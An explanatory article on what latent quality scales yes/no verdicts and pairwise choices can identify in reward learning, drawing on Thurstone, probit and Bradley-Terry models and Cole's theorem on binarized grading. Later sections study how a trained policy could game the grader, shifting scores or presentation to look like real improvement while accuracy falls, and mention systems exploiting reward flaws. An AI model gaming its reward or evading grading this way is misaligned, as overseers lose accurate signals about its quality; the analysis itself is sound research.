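# What latent scales can binary human judgments support for reward learning?

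## What does a yes/no label say about a hidden quantity?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it when they cannot specify good behaviour in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for the system to increase, and hand-written rules go wrong in well-known ways. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions systems that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Asking people avoids the need to write the rule, but they usually answer only yes or no, or pick one of two options, whereas training needs a number for every response. How far such answers determine that number is an old question in psychology, where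 it arose in studies of how people judge lifted weights and samples of handwriting.

### From labels to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers start with a model already tuned on answers written by people, and annotators then label responses to a set of prompts. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, the question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred this answer. In the training data, this preference is a single bit, which doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was.

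Next, developers fit a reward model, a function that gives each response a number, so that the numbers account for the labels as well as possible. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with a small function that maps the model's internal vector for the prompt and response (the embedding) to one value. Finally, an optimisation algorithm trains the policy, which is the AI system viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training makes high-reward responses more likely, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect and an unconstrained policy may exploit its flaws.

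A binary judgment is a label with two values. In RLHF, an annotator either gives a yes/no verdict on one response or chooses between two responses, and Kaufmann and colleagues list these as separate types of feedback. The standard procedure for language models uses choices, partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Verdicts are also used, for example in *RLBFF* (2025), a method from Nvidia. It extracts principles from human feedback, each of which a response either satisfies or does not, and trains reward models to predict which.

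### A position, some noise and a cutoff

The same picture lies behind verdicts and choices. Every response has a position on an unobserved number line, the latent scale, with better responses further up. A person who reads the response forms an impression that falls near this position, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Write *q* for the position, *e* for the random error of one reading, and *c* for the judge's cutoff, the point above which the judge says yes. The verdict on a single response is then

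yes if *q* + *e* > *c*, and no otherwise.

In a choice, the other response takes the place of the cutoff:

A if *q*<sub>A</sub> + *e*<sub>A</sub> > *q*<sub>B</sub> + *e*<sub>B</sub>, and B otherwise.

A yes/no label records only which side of a cutoff the rater's impression fell on, so an impression that barely clears the cutoff gets the same label as one that clears it easily.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the version for choices in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. He observed that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates, and he called the spread of these fluctuations its discriminal dispersion, which is wider for ambiguous specimens. The method doesn't require a physical measurement of the specimens, so he could apply it to handwriting and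 children's drawings as readily as to weights.

*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) uses the same construction for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in recommendation systems, adding noise to a hidden value for each user and item and comparing the result with zero. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) applies it to a language model that grades other models' answers, treating each pass or fail as the result of comparing an unreported score with a single cutoff. The basic argument about cutoffs doesn't depend on the judge being a machine, so it also holds for a human judge as long as the cutoff stays fixed.

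People may or may not have such a line in their heads. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and justified it by the consistency of its results.

### Identification, estimation and validity

Suppose a response passes 70% of the time. If a position of 3 on the hidden scale and a cutoff of 2 would produce that pass rate, so would a position of 13 and a cutoff of 12, provided the noise is the same. Collecting more labels would not show which pair is correct.

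In econometrics, a quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the model's assumptions, would leave only one value it could have (Lewbel, 2018, *The Identification Zoo*). With binary labels, unlimited data would give only the exact probability of each label for each response or pair. The position in the example is not identified, but its distance from the cutoff may be, depending on what one assumes about the noise.

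*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to rewards. It groups all the reward functions that would generate identical data, since a learning algorithm could end up with any of them however much data it had. This ambiguity is harmless if every reward function in the group leads to the same policy and the developer only wants the policy.

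Estimation error is a more familiar problem than a failure of identification, and it comes from having few labels. If ten people judge a response whose true pass rate is 70%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 14 percentage points; with a thousand people, it will be off by about 1.4. More labels reduce estimation error but don't fix a failure of identification, which is why Lewbel puts identification logically first. Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, similarly treat error as a separate problem from how far a numerical scale is unique.

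A scale is valid if it measures what its makers intended. A scale can be fully identified and precisely estimated but still measure the wrong thing. *Models*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on measurement in AI evaluation, describes a coding benchmark whose results form a perfectly regular scale of how much the tested systems had memorised.

Human annotators may interpret a question differently or have no settled answer to it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive, and a third as something one can act on. Each may be consistent, so checking annotators against their own earlier answers will not reveal the difference. Other annotators have no settled view and answer only because the task requires it. Using two datasets of human feedback,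 Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by about 13 points. The ratings were on a 100-point scale, so the size of these effects does not transfer to yes/no labels, but the problem still applies because a person without a settled view can give an unstable yes as easily as an unstable rating. The paper also acknowledges that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse response probably reflect stable preferences.

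There are also no correct answers to check the judgments against. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, a companion paper to Thurstone's law, points out that the law uses proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. A scale fitted to those proportions measures quality as these judges saw it.

### Order, interval and ratio scales

Labels may identify some features of a scale and leave others open, and measurement theory classifies scales by what is left open. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, was responding to a British committee of 19 that had debated for seven years, without agreeing, whether human sensation can be measured. He proposed asking which changes to a scale's numbers preserve the information they represent.

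Values on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that preserves their order, known as a monotone change, without losing information. Mineral hardness is the standard example. Replacing the values 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 8 and 27 loses nothing, because the numbers only indicate which minerals are harder than others.

Temperature in degrees Celsius is on an interval scale, which permits only affine changes. These multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting to Fahrenheit. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F. The gaps between them stay equal, but the ratios change. 20 is twice 10, but 68 is not twice 50, so calling 20 °C "twice as hot" as 10 °C reflects only how the scale is numbered.

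Length is on a ratio scale, whose values can be rescaled only by multiplying by a positive constant, so a two-metre plank is also twice as long as a one-metre plank when both are measured in feet. Luce and Suppes trace this to the physical operation of laying copies of a unit, such as a foot rule, end to end and counting them. Nobody can combine two answers into one whose quality is the sum of theirs. *Models* makes this argument about the ability of people and AI systems, and concludes that an interval scale is the most one can hope for there. The same seems true of the quality of a response.

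The type of scale determines which claims about the numbers are meaningful. "This response is better than that one" requires only an ordinal scale. "The second revision improved the answer more than the first did" compares two differences, so it requires an interval scale. "Twice as good" requires a ratio scale, and a reward model's outputs don't form one just because they have decimals.

### Why noise carries information

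It seems natural to want a judge who never wavers. For recovering a scale from verdicts, such a judge is close to useless.

Suppose a judge with a cutoff of 2.5 labels three responses at positions 1, 2 and 4. Without noise, the judge always says no, no and yes. Responses at −100, 2.4 and 2.6 would get the same labels, as would any others with the first two below the cutoff and the third above it. The labels sort responses into two groups but don't show how responses within a group differ, or even their order. If a perfectly consistent judge instead chooses the better response in every pair, the choices give a full ranking. Skalse and colleagues note that noiseless comparisons reveal only this order, so the distances between responses remain unknown.

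Random variation in a judge's impressions makes it possible to recover the distances between responses from yes/no labels. Suppose each reading shifts the impression by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Over many readings, the response at 1 passes 7% of the time, the response at 2 passes 31% of the time, and the response at 4 passes 93% of the time. Anyone who knows the shape of the noise can work backwards from these rates and place the responses 1.5 below the cutoff, 0.5 below it and 1.5 above it. This correctly makes the gap between the last two twice the gap between the first two.

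Noise in binary ratings can make it possible to recover the hidden values, an effect engineers call dithering. Davenport and colleagues show that without noise, very different hidden values can produce the same complete table of binary ratings, even when the hidden structure is of the simplest kind. They prove that with noise, the values can be recovered accurately, sometimes as accurately as if they had been observed directly. The proof assumes that the hidden values are bounded and follow a fairly simple pattern across users and items, and that the curve linking value to probability is known. They also tested the method on film ratings that people had given on a five-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to one bit. It did significantly better than a standard method that had access to the full ratings. This result is encouraging about prediction, but good predictions do not by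 themselves show that the distances between hidden values are right.

Inferring a hidden quantity from yes/no labels depends on assumptions about the noise in the judgments. For choices, the usual assumption is that the probability of preferring one response rises with the difference in quality along an S-shaped logistic curve. Skalse and colleagues stress that comparisons reveal distance because of this assumption, and that they would not do so under many other kinds of noise. The noise may also be larger for some responses than for others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers from 1927, works through an example with three specimens, each 1.5 times as noisy as the one below it. Judges prefer the second to the first, and the third to the second, 71% of the time in each case. Someone who assumed equal noise would conclude that the two distances were equal, but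 one is two thirds of the other.

Noise also has to be large enough to change some labels. A response that passes every time could lie anywhere well above the cutoff. Thurstone warned that an observed proportion of 0.99 is a less reliable guide to distance than one of 0.55, and gave it less weight.

An AI judge with no memory can grade the same response a thousand times, but *Models* points out that memory and fatigue spoil such repetitions with people, so their underlying probability is never directly observed. Researchers pool the verdicts of different people instead. Thurstone thought this acceptable for practical purposes if the group is not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of the specimens, a condition that annotators of contested prompts may well not meet. Inconsistent choices also don't always show that two responses are close in quality. Ghafouri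 and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference. An even split is harder to interpret, because it could come from two responses of nearly equal quality or from annotators with no view at all.

It helps to distinguish a fitted scale's zero, unit and spacing. The zero is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every position and every cutoff changes no label. Thurstone took one specimen as the origin. The unit is similarly arbitrary. Cole shows that stretching the whole scale about the cutoff, including the noise, also changes no label, so distance is usually measured in multiples of the noise. Thurstone called such a unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value* (1959).

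Spacing means the relative size of the gaps between responses, and it is determined by the assumed shape of the noise. Moving the zero can turn responses at 1, 2 and 4 into 11, 12 and 14, and changing the unit can turn them into 10, 20 and 40. In both cases the second gap is still twice the first. Placing the responses at 1, 2 and 3 instead preserves their ranking but makes the two gaps equal.

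## What can yes/no verdicts on single responses identify?

A judge says yes to a response when its quality *q* plus a random error *e* exceeds a cutoff τ. If the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the pass rate is Φ((*q* − τ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The condition for a yes is *e* > τ − *q*. Dividing both sides by σ gives *e*/σ > (τ − *q*)/σ, where *e*/σ has a standard deviation of 1. A bell curve is symmetric, so the chance that *e*/σ lies above (τ − *q*)/σ equals the chance that it lies below (*q* − τ)/σ. Therefore

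P(yes) = Φ((*q* − τ)/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Statisticians call this a probit model.

Each pass rate matches exactly one value of the ratio (*q* − τ)/σ, so an analyst who knows the pass rate can apply the inverse of Φ to recover the ratio. But the verdicts don't determine *q*, τ and σ individually. A response with a quality of 3, a cutoff of 2 and noise of 1 passes 84% of the time, as does one with a quality of 30, a cutoff of 20 and noise of 10, or one with a quality of 7, a cutoff of 5 and noise of 2.

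Suppose a judge applies one cutoff, with one level of noise, to 100 responses. Unlimited verdicts would reveal 100 pass rates, but the model has 102 unknowns: the 100 qualities, the cutoff and the noise level. Analysts therefore set the cutoff to 0 and the noise level to 1, which fixes the scale's zero and unit. Because only these two choices are arbitrary, the qualities form an interval scale, provided that the noise follows the assumed bell curve and its level is the same for every response.

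*Identification and Decompositions in Probit and Logit Models* (2017) describes fixing the noise as a typical requirement of such models. Van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, discuss experiments in which people report whether they detected a faint signal. They compare the fitted numbers to a car's fuel efficiency, a ratio of litres to kilometres that means little without the kilometres.

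### Three pass rates

Take three responses with true pass rates of 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98. Running Φ backwards places them at about 0, 1.0 and 2.05. The first lies exactly at the cutoff, and each of the others is about one unit above the one before. The pass rate rises by 34 percentage points in the first step and by only 14 in the second, but on the fitted scale the steps are nearly equal. (A logistic curve in place of the bell curve would space the same three responses differently.)

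The differences in pass rate between responses also depend on where the cutoff lies. If the judge raised the cutoff by one unit, the three responses would pass about 16%, 50% and 85% of the time. The two differences would then be almost equal, even though the responses were the same. The distances between fitted positions would not change.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives a human example of the same effect. In a memory test, one person recognises 84% of the faces shown earlier and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of new faces. Another claims to recognise 98% of the old faces and 50% of the new ones. The first person is right more often, 84% of the time against 74%. But if the noise is equal for old and new faces, the old faces lie about two units above the new ones for both people, and the second person has a lower cutoff.

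### When judges are less consistent about one response

Suppose that impressions of the third response vary twice as much as impressions of the other two, perhaps because it is long or ambiguous. Its pass rate of 0.98 still places it 2.05 noise units above the cutoff, but each unit is now twice as large. This puts it at 4.1 on the scale of the other two responses, making the second step about three times the first. The extra noise implies higher quality because a response with such varied impressions would fail more than 2% of the time unless its average were far above the cutoff.

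The error can also go in the opposite direction. If impressions of the third response varied only 0.45 times as much as impressions of the others, it would lie at 0.92, below the second response, which passes less often. So without an assumption about noise, pass rates don't even determine the order of two responses on the same side of the cutoff. If the noise is symmetric, they do determine which side a response is on, because a response that passes more than half the time lies above the cutoff however large its noise is.

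Yes/no verdicts can't test whether the noise is equal across responses, because each response has only one pass rate, which its position on the latent scale already fully explains. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, make this point about human detection tasks. They find the assumption of equal noise particularly doubtful and say that checking it requires graded ratings.

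Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, warned that comparing fitted effects between groups can mislead when the groups differ in unexplained variation. Williams (2024), in a handout with the same title, reproduces Allison's data on whether biochemists became associate professors. If the noise is assumed equal, each published article seems to have counted less than half as much for women as for men. One of Allison's models instead gives every predictor the same effect for both sexes and makes the noise about 35% larger for women. Williams fitted another model with equal noise, in which every predictor has a 26% weaker effect for women. The two models fit equally well to the last reported decimal and predict the same probabilities of promotion, so those probabilities are safe to compare. But the first model implies that decisions about women were less predictable,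 while the second implies that women got less credit for the same record. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption from outside the data.

The choice of unit can also change which explanation an analyst prefers. van Maanen and Miletić simulated 20 people who each gave 200 yes/no answers. A background factor caused the differences in their cutoffs, and their noise also differed somewhat. With everyone's noise set to 1 in the analysis, the factor correlated strongly with the cutoff, which was correct. With everyone's signal strength set to 1 instead, the factor correlated most strongly with the noise.

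### Estimating a position from a few verdicts

In practice nobody knows the true pass rates. If a response gets *m* yes verdicts out of *K*, the natural estimate of its pass rate *p* is *m*/*K*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*). The standard error is largest when *p* is one half, at 0.5/√*K*. With ten verdicts, that maximum is about 0.158, and the estimate can take only 11 values.

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) used ten verdicts per response as a training reward. The verdicts came from an AI model, GPT-5 Mini, which judged whether the response could plausibly be its own. A full run needed 80,000 verdicts for 8,000 responses, and the paper warns that ten verdicts per response will often rank similar responses in the wrong order. Training still raised the model's accuracy on three of four tasks, by 7 to 16 percentage points, with one run per task. On the fourth,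 accuracy fell by 23 points as the model drifted into an answer format that the test did not accept.

The same sampling error applies to ten independent human verdicts, although the ten people also have different cutoffs. In the three-response example, with ten verdicts per response, the second response would tie or beat the third about 24% of the time.

Converting a pass rate into a position magnifies its error, especially near the ends of the scale, where Φ is almost flat. With 1,000 verdicts each, the standard error of the position is about 0.04 for the first response and about 0.09 for the third, even though the third response's pass rate is more precise.

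With few verdicts, the third response often has no finite position. In about 82% of samples of ten verdicts it would pass every time, and a pass rate of 1 corresponds to a position of plus infinity, just as a rate of 0 corresponds to minus infinity. Analysts avoid infinite positions by adding a prior, which in practice means adding a few imaginary verdicts. Laplace's rule adds one yes and one no, so the estimate becomes (*m* + 1)/(*K* + 2). This is equivalent to assuming beforehand that every pass rate is equally likely. *Establishing New Mappings between Familiar Phones*, a study of how people hear foreign sounds, used the rule for listeners with rates of 0 or 1, and the experiment with GPT-5 Mini used it in its reward. A hearing-aid study, *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, instead added half a yes and half a no, which turned 24 detections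 out of 24 into 24.5 out of 25.

The choice of correction matters when verdicts are few. Ten yes verdicts out of ten give a position of 1.38 under Laplace's rule and 1.69 under the hearing-aid study's rule. A thousand out of a thousand give 3.09 under Laplace's rule, so a response that never fails can move up the scale just because more people judged it. *New improved gamma*, a paper on measuring how well people judge their own memory, warns that such corrections can distort rates considerably when counts are low. Laplace's rule also pulls estimates towards one half, so with ten verdicts, a response with a true pass rate of 0.98 gets an average estimate of 0.90.

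### Several criteria, each with its own stretch

Developers often collect several verdicts on a response, one for each criterion in a rubric. Compute as Teacher, a training method Cole mentions, rewards a response for the fraction of criteria it meets. Cole proves that the pattern of agreement between criteria doesn't supply the missing unit, at least when the underlying scores follow bell curves.

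The model gives response *i* an unreported score on each criterion *j*:

*S*<sub>ij</sub> = λ<sub>j</sub>θ<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>ij</sub>.

The general factor θ<sub>i</sub> affects all the criteria. The loading λ<sub>j</sub> measures how strongly it affects criterion *j*, and ε<sub>ij</sub> is independent noise specific to that criterion. Across the responses a policy produces, θ is normally distributed with mean *m* and variance *c*. A response passes criterion *j* if *S*<sub>ij</sub> exceeds the cutoff τ<sub>j</sub>. Ordinary improvement in the policy means that *m*, *c* or both change while the loadings, the cutoffs and the criterion noise stay fixed.

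Cole's model uses the spread of scores across many responses to many prompts, whereas σ in the three-response example measured how much impressions of a single response vary. The algebra is the same. If the scores on a criterion have mean μ and standard deviation *s*, the policy's pass rate on that criterion is Φ((μ − τ)/*s*).

Cole's theorem compares two policies and assumes that the scores of each are jointly normal, meaning that they follow bell curves both singly and in combination. It doesn't require the single general factor. The policies produce every combination of passes and fails equally often if and only if, for each criterion, some positive number *d*<sub>j</sub> satisfies

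μ′<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>j</sub> = *d*<sub>j</sub>(μ<sub>j</sub> − τ<sub>j</sub>) and *s*′<sub>j</sub> = *d*<sub>j</sub>*s*<sub>j</sub>,

with the correlations between criteria unchanged. The primes mark the second policy. Each *d*<sub>j</sub> is a stretch of one criterion's scores about its own cutoff, and it can differ from criterion to criterion.

The proof compares two policies. If they pass a criterion equally often, their mean scores are the same number of standard deviations from the cutoff. If they also pass each pair of criteria together equally often, the correlations must match, because the chance of passing both rises steadily with the correlation. The spread of each criterion's scores remains undetermined, because stretching the scores about the cutoff moves none of them across it and so changes no verdicts.

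Suppose that scores on one criterion average 1 above the cutoff with a standard deviation of 1, so 84% of responses pass. Stretching the scores away from the cutoff by a factor of 1.5 raises passing scores and lowers failing ones. The mean is now 1.5 above the cutoff and the standard deviation is 1.5, but 84% still pass. A factor of 0.5 would pull all the scores towards the cutoff, and the verdicts would again be identical. Adding a criterion gives more information about the general factor, but it also adds another free stretch, so a rubric with seven yes/no criteria has seven.

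If we don't assume bell curves, the verdicts tell us even less about the scores. We could change the scores in any way that preserves their order and keeps the cutoffs fixed, and every verdict would stay the same. For example, we could stretch only the scores of the passing responses.

### How a third grade fixes the unit

Letting the judge also report that a response partly meets the criterion adds a second cutoff. In the example above, with the pass cutoff at 0 and the lower cutoff at −1, 13.6% of responses fall between the two before the stretch. After a stretch of 1.5, only 11.1% do, so the stretch changes the share of middle grades even though the pass rate stays the same.

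More generally, the share of scores above each cutoff shows how many standard deviations separate that cutoff from the mean. Subtracting these two numbers gives the distance between the cutoffs in standard deviations. If the cutoffs are fixed, this distance determines the standard deviation, and *d*<sub>j</sub> = 1 is the only stretch that leaves the frequency of each of the three grades unchanged. The gap between the cutoffs then replaces the noise as the unit. Assuming normal distributions, a fourth or fifth grade does not restrict the stretch further. If one criterion has only yes/no verdicts, its stretch remains undetermined even when the other criteria are graded.

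A third grade would also settle the earlier puzzle about the third response, if judges kept an additional cutoff at 1. The response would clear that cutoff 85% of the time with ordinary noise and 94% of the time with doubled noise.

Researchers studying human answers reached the same result before Cole applied it to rewards. In *Implications of Alternative Parameterizations in Structural Equation Models for Longitudinal Categorical Variables*, Bianconcini and Bollen (2025) explain that analysts commonly set the first two cutoffs to 0 and 1, which lets them estimate both the mean and the spread of a latent variable. Yes/no answers have only one cutoff and one proportion at each time, which can't determine both. In *Why the binary latent growth model is not a special case*, Lim and Kim (2026) reach the same conclusion about studies that track people over time. Holding one cutoff constant gives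 every wave of a survey the same zero but not the same unit, which they argue makes estimates of change from yes/no data more likely to be biased.

Bianconcini and Bollen also show that the choice of an arbitrary unit can change a study's conclusions. They analysed surveys of 5,309 young Americans, who had given yes/no answers about illegal drug use and graded answers about depression and general health. Under the usual convention of equal noise in every year, neither depression nor general health significantly predicted later drug use. General health had an effect under a convention that let the noise change between years, and depressive symptoms had an effect under another that fixed two cutoffs for the graded answers.

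### Why the theorem also covers human judges

Cole's experiments used an AI judge and no human validation, but the theorem concerns only how a score becomes a report, so it applies to human judges too. Stretching a person's scores around a fixed cutoff can't be detected from their yes/no verdicts either.

This remedy is harder to apply to human yes/no judgments. Cole's judge had already given graded scores, so the developer only had to stop merging them into pass and fail. If annotators saw only "yes" and "no" buttons, there is no middle grade to recover, so the developer would have to collect new judgments with a middle option. People would also have to mean the same thing by "partly" throughout the project. Even Cole's AI judge, which never changed, did not meet this condition exactly. Its fitted cutoffs drifted during training by more than sampling error would explain on both MATH (competition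 mathematics) and SciBench (university science problems).

### Cole's tests

Cole trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on both sets of problems. A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria. Cole estimated the loadings, cutoffs and noise from 8,192 early responses in each subject and held them fixed. He then stretched one criterion at a time, which made 14 constructed cases across the two subjects.

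With pass/fail verdicts, the distributions before and after each stretch were identical, as the theorem requires. With three grades, a stretch of 1.5 changed the distribution in all 14 cases. Cole measured the change by total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.11. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 1,024 responses detected the change at least 96.5% of the time.

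That detection rate is an upper limit for a real monitor, because the test only involved choosing between two exactly known distributions. A developer would have to estimate the original distribution and wouldn't know what change to look for. Cole also stretched the judge's actual scores instead of the fitted bell curves. The verdicts again stayed the same and the three-grade results again changed, so the effect isn't just a product of the fitted model. It's unclear how well a middle grade would work with people. It accounted for about 17% of the AI judge's grades, and human annotators might use it much less or much more.

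### A shift that no grading reveals

Some changes can't be detected even from exact scores. For example, a policy might learn a confident style that raises its score on each criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion responds to the general factor. In Cole's model, this is indistinguishable from an increase in *m*, so it looks like real improvement. Cole proves that, with the spread unchanged, a uniform shift in scores can look like ordinary improvement only if it has these proportions. Shifts in other proportions are detectable in principle, even from pass/fail verdicts.

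Cole constructed an example on the MATH data in which the general factor rose in one version and fell in the other, where a matching shift made up the difference. Under the model, the two policies differed by 18 percentage points in how often they answered correctly. Yet each of the 2,187 possible combinations of seven three-level grades was as common for one policy as for the other, apart from rounding error. More grades would not distinguish the policies, because the scores themselves have the same distribution. A developer would need other evidence, such as a check of the answers.

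This second result depends on the single general factor, and the evidence for that factor is mixed. On MATH and SciBench, Cole's model of ordinary improvement predicted the changes in pass rates during training much better than assuming no change, though its errors were well beyond what sampling noise would explain. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on four criteria, the model did worse than assuming no change. Cole suggests that the clinical tasks are so varied that the criteria improve separately, and does not interpret the fitted factor there. The stretch result is unaffected because it doesn't need a general factor.

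Cole also looked for policies that reached the blind spot without anyone constructing them. Ten training runs rewarded good presentation and penalised sound reasoning, and all ten left a pattern in the verdicts that ordinary improvement could not explain. Four searches through pools of existing responses found no exact blind attack either. In one search, reweighting the responses raised the reward by 3 percentage points and lowered accuracy by more than 4, but met neither Cole's threshold for harm nor the one for concealment. In another, selecting responses for presentation alone raised accuracy. The searches covered only a few pools from one small model, and Cole leaves open whether a trained policy could end up in the blind spot.

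## What changes when the judgment is a choice between two responses?

A choice between two responses involves no cutoff. The outcome depends on the difference in their quality and on how much the gap between the reader's impressions of them varies from one reading to the next. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment is the equation for this relationship.

### Thurstone's law

Let σ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>B</sub> be the standard deviations of the errors for the two responses, and let *r* be the correlation between the errors made in the same judgment. If the errors follow bell curves, so does their difference, with variance σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>. Therefore

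P(A over B) = Φ((*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>) / √(σ<sub>A</sub>² + σ<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r*σ<sub>A</sub>σ<sub>B</sub>)).

*Three Psychophysical Laws* gives the same equation solved for the distance, which equals the square root multiplied by Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*), where *p* is the proportion of judges who prefer A.

The correlation *r* between the two errors matters because people judge the responses together. A judge in a generous mood rates both more highly, which makes *r* positive, and the shared error cancels out of the comparison. If an excellent response makes the other look worse, *r* is negative. When two responses are one unit apart and each is judged with noise of standard deviation 1, judges prefer the better one 76% of the time if *r* is 0, 84% if it is 0.5, and 72% if it is −0.5.

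The law has too many unknowns to use in this form, because each pair of specimens adds only one proportion and also adds an unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore assumed the same correlation for all pairs. If one specimen sets the zero and the unit of the scale, five specimens give ten proportions for nine unknowns. He gave five as the smallest number of specimens that would work.

He went on to list simpler versions, ending with Case V, in which the noise is independent and equal for all specimens. The difference between two impressions then has a standard deviation of √2 times the noise of one, so with noise of 1,

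*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub> = 1.41 × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*).

A comparison involves two noisy impressions, so a response with a one-unit lead wins only 76% of the time, while a response one unit above a fixed cutoff passes 84% of the time. If the noise in the two impressions were correlated to the same degree for every pair, only the unit of the scale would change. Thurstone thought Case V, which assumes equal noise, was good enough for "rather coarse scaling", but he warned against making that assumption "without experimental test".

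### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward learning uses a logistic curve instead of the bell curve. Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, traces the model back at least to Ernst Zermelo in 1929, though it takes its name from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Each item has a positive strength γ, and

P(A over B) = γ<sub>A</sub> / (γ<sub>A</sub> + γ<sub>B</sub>).

The odds of A over B are therefore γ<sub>A</sub>/γ<sub>B</sub>. If *q* is the natural logarithm of γ, the formula becomes

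P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*q*<sub>A</sub> − *q*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>),

which again depends only on a difference. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 1.1. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, treats Case V and Bradley-Terry as two members of one family, which differ only in the curve that turns a difference into a probability.

In reward learning, *q* is the reward model's output for a prompt and response. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Liu and colleagues describe this as a logistic regression on differences when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The penalty for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice. It is 0.69 if the two responses have equal rewards, 0.31 if the preferred response's reward is higher by 1, and 0.05 if it is higher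 by 3.

### Differences without a zero

Since the logistic curve never takes the same value twice, each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in score. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use this to explain Skalse and colleagues' result that unlimited comparisons determine all the scores up to a single added constant. The result assumes that the noise level is known. In practice that level is set by convention, as it is for verdicts, and *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025) sets it to 1 in Thurstone's model. Choices therefore identify differences in quality in units of noise, which gives an interval scale, as yes/no verdicts do under equal noise.

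However, zero means something different on the two scales. With yes/no verdicts, if the analyst sets the cutoff to 0, the judge accepts responses above 0 more often than not. With choices, the analyst usually sets one item's score to 0 or makes the scores average 0, so a score above 0 doesn't show that the judge would find the response acceptable.

Suppose a judge's cutoff for an acceptable answer is 0. One pair of responses lies at 3 and 2, and another at −2 and −3. Under Case V, the judge would prefer the better response 76% of the time in both pairs. If asked to judge each response separately, the same judge would accept each one in the first pair at least 97% of the time and each one in the second pair at most 3% of the time. Similarly, Cattelan notes that two people can state identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. *Comparative judgments as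 an alternative to ratings* (2004) calls this the common problem of comparative methods.

Choices between two responses don't set a zero point on the scale, which matters whenever a developer needs a minimum standard. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) recommends using AI judges to compare systems but warns that win rates alone can't support safety thresholds or absolute guarantees. Its data come from AI judges, but the warning follows from asking which response is better, so it applies equally to human choices.

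An advantage of choices, which Cattelan notes, is that they can separate items that fall into the same like/dislike category. If the judge gave ten verdicts on each response in the first pair, both responses would pass all ten about 78% of the time, and the verdicts would show no difference between them. In ten comparisons, the judge would choose the better response about eight times on average.

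### Which responses need to be compared

Suppose annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare responses across the two pairs. Adding 5 to the scores of both C and D wouldn't change the choice probabilities within either pair, so the data can't place the pairs relative to each other. Hunter credits the general condition to Lester Ford, who observed in 1957 that if two groups are never compared, there is no basis for rating a member of one against a member of the other. A chain of comparisons is enough to connect them. If annotators also compared B with C, unlimited data would determine the distance from A to D without a direct comparison.

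Finite estimates require that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other (Ford's condition). A connected set of comparisons is not enough. If one group won every comparison against the other, raising all of that group's scores would always improve the fit, so no finite set of scores would be best.

Missing connections are a failure of identification, while one-sided results are a problem of estimation. Both models give the weaker response some chance of winning, so it will win at least once given enough repetitions.

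One-sided results are unavoidable when each pair has a single label, as in the PRISM example about South Africa's president. The penalty keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows, so the best-fitting lead for that pair alone is infinite. A finite lead requires something more, such as labels on similar responses or an extra penalty on large scores. Cattelan describes this kind of extra penalty for sports leagues in which one player has won every match.

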